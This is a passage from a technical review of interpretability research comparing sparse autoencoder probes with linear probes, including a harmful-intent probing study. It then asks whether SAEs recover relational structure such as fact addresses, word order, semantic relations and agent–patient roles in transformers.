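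For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes as an option and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes as an option. They had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and, in a direct comparison with logistic regression, flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

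They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One dataset asked whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier study from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets:

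| SAE probes | Competing probes | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either | Last token, or a linear probe that learns which tokens to weight | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared once the competing probes could also use every token.

SAEs were more helpful for finding mistakes in datasets. One latent that distinguished human from AI-written text responded mainly to full stops, which the AI texts usually ended with. But logistic regression exposed the same problem when the researchers checked which tokens it scored highest.

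### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for whether a user's request has harmful intent, a property that matters for safety. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Others quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. The jailbreaks and innocent tasks in the test set did not appear in training.

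An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority.

In the discussion that followed, Sam Marks objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if an SAE decomposed every activation perfectly. The objection is fair for the probes restricted to 20 latents, but it does not apply to another of the team's experiments, in which linear probes on the whole reconstruction ĥ still did significantly worse than probes on the original activations. The SAE had lost some of the information about harmful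 intent, or at least made it harder to read.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary by Kantamneni's team, describes the first revisions of these findings as "substantially more negative" for SAEs than the results in an earlier post. The team's paper cites a 2025 study in which SAE probes outperformed other probes on safety-related datasets, but that study compared them only with probes on a single token. The team also compared eight SAE designs released in 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones were slightly, but not significantly, better.

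### A two-layer network that stores facts

A probe can easily beat an SAE when it has labels for the property of interest. It is harder to tell whether SAEs reveal structure in a network whose workings researchers already understand. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) tests this on a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a team member's account of what appears to be the same project, gives the details.

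Each prompt contains five to eight facts. A fact consists of an entity, a relation, an answer and a comma, as in "Alice lives in Paris,". The prompt then gives a relation and an entity, and the network has to produce the matching answer. After training on 16 million prompts, the network got every test question right.

At each comma, one attention head in the first layer writes the fact's entity and relation, and the other head writes the answer. In the second layer, the question's last token compares its own entity and relation with those at every comma, then copies the answer from the best match. It attended most to the right comma in every test prompt.

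Linear probes identified the joint address with 100% accuracy. There were 1,000 combinations of entity and relation, so the network could have given each its own unrelated vector. Instead, the average vector for each combination was almost exactly

address = μ + u_entity + v_relation

where μ is the same for every fact. This sum explained 99.8% of the variance between combinations, and even for the worst-fitting one the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.992.

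An experiment tested whether the network uses the address. Copying the address that matched the question to the comma of a different fact left the network's output split between the two answers. Also corrupting the address at the original comma switched the output firmly to the other fact's answer, which is the specific change that the definition of use requires.

Adding the two vectors does not lose the pairing, as it would in a bag of features, because each comma holds only one fact.

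### What the SAEs recovered

The researchers then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight active at a time, on the activations at the commas. The reconstructions explained at least 99.7% of the variance, and the network still answered every question correctly when it used them. For each entity, relation, combination and answer, the researchers looked for the latent that identified it best. They scored these latents with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the property is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the property is present).

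| Property | Location | Linear probe accuracy | Best latents, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 100% | 0.778 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 100% | 0.195 |
| Answer | Residual stream | 100% | 0.958 |

The score of 0.195 looks like the clearest failure, but an ideal SAE could score about the same. Because the address is a sum, the natural dictionary has one latent for each entity and one for each relation, and none for the combinations. The 1,000 combinations and 100 possible answers suggest that there were 100 entities and 10 relations. A perfect latent for Alice would then be active for all ten of her relations. As a detector of "Alice, lives in", it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.1, which gives

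F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.18

Such a dictionary would still represent the whole address. If each of the two latents has a value of 1 when active, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both the right entity and the right relation are active. The dictionary would also describe the network better than 1,000 separate latents would, since the network builds the address from two parts.

The scores for entities and relations are better evidence that the SAE failed. A clean split would give an F1 of 1 for both, but the SAE scored well below that even at the head's output, where nothing else was mixed in. Address recovery was even weaker in the residual stream. The reconstruction preserved the information, but it could not be read from any small set of latents.

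The training objective may explain this. An SAE with 1,024 latents has room for either the split dictionary or one latent per combination. A clean split needs only three active latents, two for the address and one for the answer, so allowing eight permits both solutions and many messier ones. The standard sparsity penalty might even favor the combinations. If u and v have equal length and are at right angles, the penalty is 1.41 times that length with a single latent for their sum, and 2 times that length with a separate latent for each.

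*Investigating Relational Composition* treats the result as a small, partial example of the "dark matter" that Wattenberg and Viégas warned about, because the SAEs did recover parts of the address. The result comes from a toy network, but Dai and colleagues' grid suggests that Llama 3 8B also locates facts by an entity number and a relation number.

### Order stored as strength

A relation can also appear only in how strongly an SAE's latents activate. *Order by Scale* describes a small attention-only transformer that records the order of two items by adding them with different weights. For example, it might store "cat, dog" as 0.7 cat + 0.3 dog and "dog, cat" as 0.3 cat + 0.7 dog. Latents for "cat" and "dog" would be active in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only which latents were active would see no difference.

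In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, SAEs trained on this kind of network learned a latent whose value correlated at 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first item than to the second. Rescaling this latent swapped the order of the output in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for order, but a label based on the texts that activate it would probably not describe what its value means.

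*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues more generally that each SAE design assumes concepts have a certain geometry, such as being separable by a flat boundary, and may miss concepts that lack it.

Researchers have also used SAEs to find relational features in networks that solve mazes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) looked for features representing connections between neighbouring cells, after earlier work had struggled to intervene on features found by linear probes. Comparing mazes with and without a given connection was not enough to identify the right latents, so the researchers trained decision trees to find them.

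### Synonyms, opposites and categories

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied relations between word meanings in larger models. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, from the dictionary database WordNet. A hypernym is a more general term and a hyponym a more specific one. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the activations over all tokens. They then trained a linear probe to choose among the five categories. No word appeared in both the training and the test set.

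They also ran activations through SAEs and selected the latents with the largest probe weights for each relation, 256 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. They added these latents to unrelated pairs, or removed them from related pairs, and checked whether the probe's answer changed:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy, GPT-2 | Accuracy, Llama | Switched to the relation after adding (Llama) | Lost the relation after removing (Llama) |
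|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | 54% | 74% | 66% | 24% |
| Antonymy | happy, sad | 73% | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| Hypernymy | dog, animal | 56% | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponymy | dog, beagle | 64% | 84% | 75% | 41% |
| None | dog, table | 68% | 93% | – | – |

The accuracies are for the best layer, and guessing would score 20%. The "switched" column shows the net increase in the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the relation. Intervening on random latents had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2 and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the interventions had small or unstable effects.

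As Diera and Scherp state explicitly, these interventions show which latents the probe relies on, not which ones Llama uses. They changed the probe's input and never measured Llama's output. They also chose latents with large probe weights, so it would be surprising if changing 256 of them had no effect on the probe.

Spelling may also partly explain the near-perfect score for antonyms. Many of WordNet's opposites share a stem, such as "happy" and "unhappy", and a probe could learn this pattern without any general representation of opposition. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that synonymy was hard to identify and that relations between general and specific terms were clearer. But on antonymy, a baseline of fixed word vectors outperformed all three language models tested.

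Hypernymy and hyponymy are closer to the problem of agent and patient, because reversing the words reverses the relation. Diera and Scherp swapped the words in each test sentence and inverted the label. For Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy. They conclude that the models represent direction in an unbalanced way. But even 65% shows that the activations carry information about direction. A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label both ways round, so if it was right 89% of the time before the swap, it could be right at most 11% of the time after it. The probe might still combine "the first word is general" with "the second word is specific" without detecting that the two words belong to the same category. The unrelated pairs only partly guard against this, since two random words may rarely differ as much in generality as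 a hypernym and its hyponym.

### Building an SAE from roles and fillers

If a sentence's activation is a tensor product representation (TPR), it can also be written as a sparse sum, using the slot-and-word code described earlier. For Zhang and McCoy's sentences about occupations, only three of the 159 directions would be active at a time.

Zhang and McCoy built SAEs from their fitted TPRs and report that these performed comparably to SAEs trained in the standard way. This shows that an SAE can represent roles, but not that standard training would find them, because Zhang and McCoy chose the roles and every sentence had the same structure. An SAE's list of directions also omits the shared parts that make a TPR distinctive.

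Ordinary SAE training may not separate a noun's agent and patient roles. Suppose that "lawyer as agent" and "lawyer as patient" are vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A single latent pointing halfway between them captures (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the squared length of each. Separate latents for the two roles would recover only the remaining 10%. Using the extra latent for a noun the SAE doesn't yet cover would recover 90% of the squared length of that noun's vectors, which would reduce reconstruction error more unless the noun is more than nine times rarer than "lawyer". An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and have a clean "lawyer" latent, but lose the component that distinguishes agent from patient.

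### Proposed repairs

One remedy is to train the SAE with labels. Yang and colleagues first train an SAE as usual, then reserve one latent for each relation they care about and continue training with extra loss terms. One term trains the SAE to activate the right latent, another penalizes the remaining latents for carrying the same information, and a third trains a small additional network to predict the answer from the reserved latents alone.

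Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, fine-tuned to answer questions about where 1,000 invented people were born, where they went to university, and similar facts. With six relations, switching from one relation's latent to another's made the model answer the question about the second relation in 94.8% of attempts. On a harder task with 20 relations, where the model had to follow two in a row ("the classmate of the mentor of Barbara"), the success rate was four times that of an ordinary SAE. They note that the tidy mapping between latents and relations is a product of their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. The latents represent which relation a question is about, but not who fills each role in it.

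Deng, Hu and colleagues kept ordinary SAEs but grouped their latents. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked latents in neighbouring layers whose values rose and fell together over a prompt, after discarding those active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Some of the resulting groups corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital of". They then removed one group and strengthened another:

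| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For example, replacing China with Nigeria and "capital of" with "language of" changed "Beijing" to "English". This tests whether the model uses the SAE latents, and the results for countries show that the latents can separate a relation from the concept it applies to. The weak results for verbs suggest that the method's success depends heavily on the task.

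A third approach builds structure into the dictionary. A bilinear decoder would compute the direction for "lawyer as agent" from one vector for "lawyer" and one for "agent", while a block-structured dictionary would reserve a group of latents for each role. Either would record which latents share a word or a role. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's factored Othello probe has the bilinear form, but they trained it with the contents of every square as labels, so its success doesn't show that an unsupervised dictionary would find the same structure.

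Two other proposals address more general weaknesses of SAEs, but neither lets an SAE identify which filler belongs to which role. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* traces one weakness to the encoder, which has to find the active features in a single fixed step. Slower methods that search for the best sparse combination separately for each activation can avoid the resulting errors. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues add a small linear component beside the SAE to absorb the part of the activation that isn't sparse.

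### Looking for "lawyer as agent"

None of these studies reports that an SAE trained without labels on a large language model learned a latent for a particular noun in a particular role. This is weak evidence that no such latents exist, because the studies did not look for them. Zhang and McCoy's directions for subjects and objects come closest, but Zhang and McCoy built those directions from roles they had specified.

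A search for a "lawyer as agent" latent would need an ordinary "lawyer" latent as its baseline. If a lawyer is the agent in half of the sentences that mention one, the ordinary latent detects "lawyer as agent" with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A candidate would have to score well above that. The search should also use the same sentence structures and token positions as the test proposed earlier for a linear probe of the agent.
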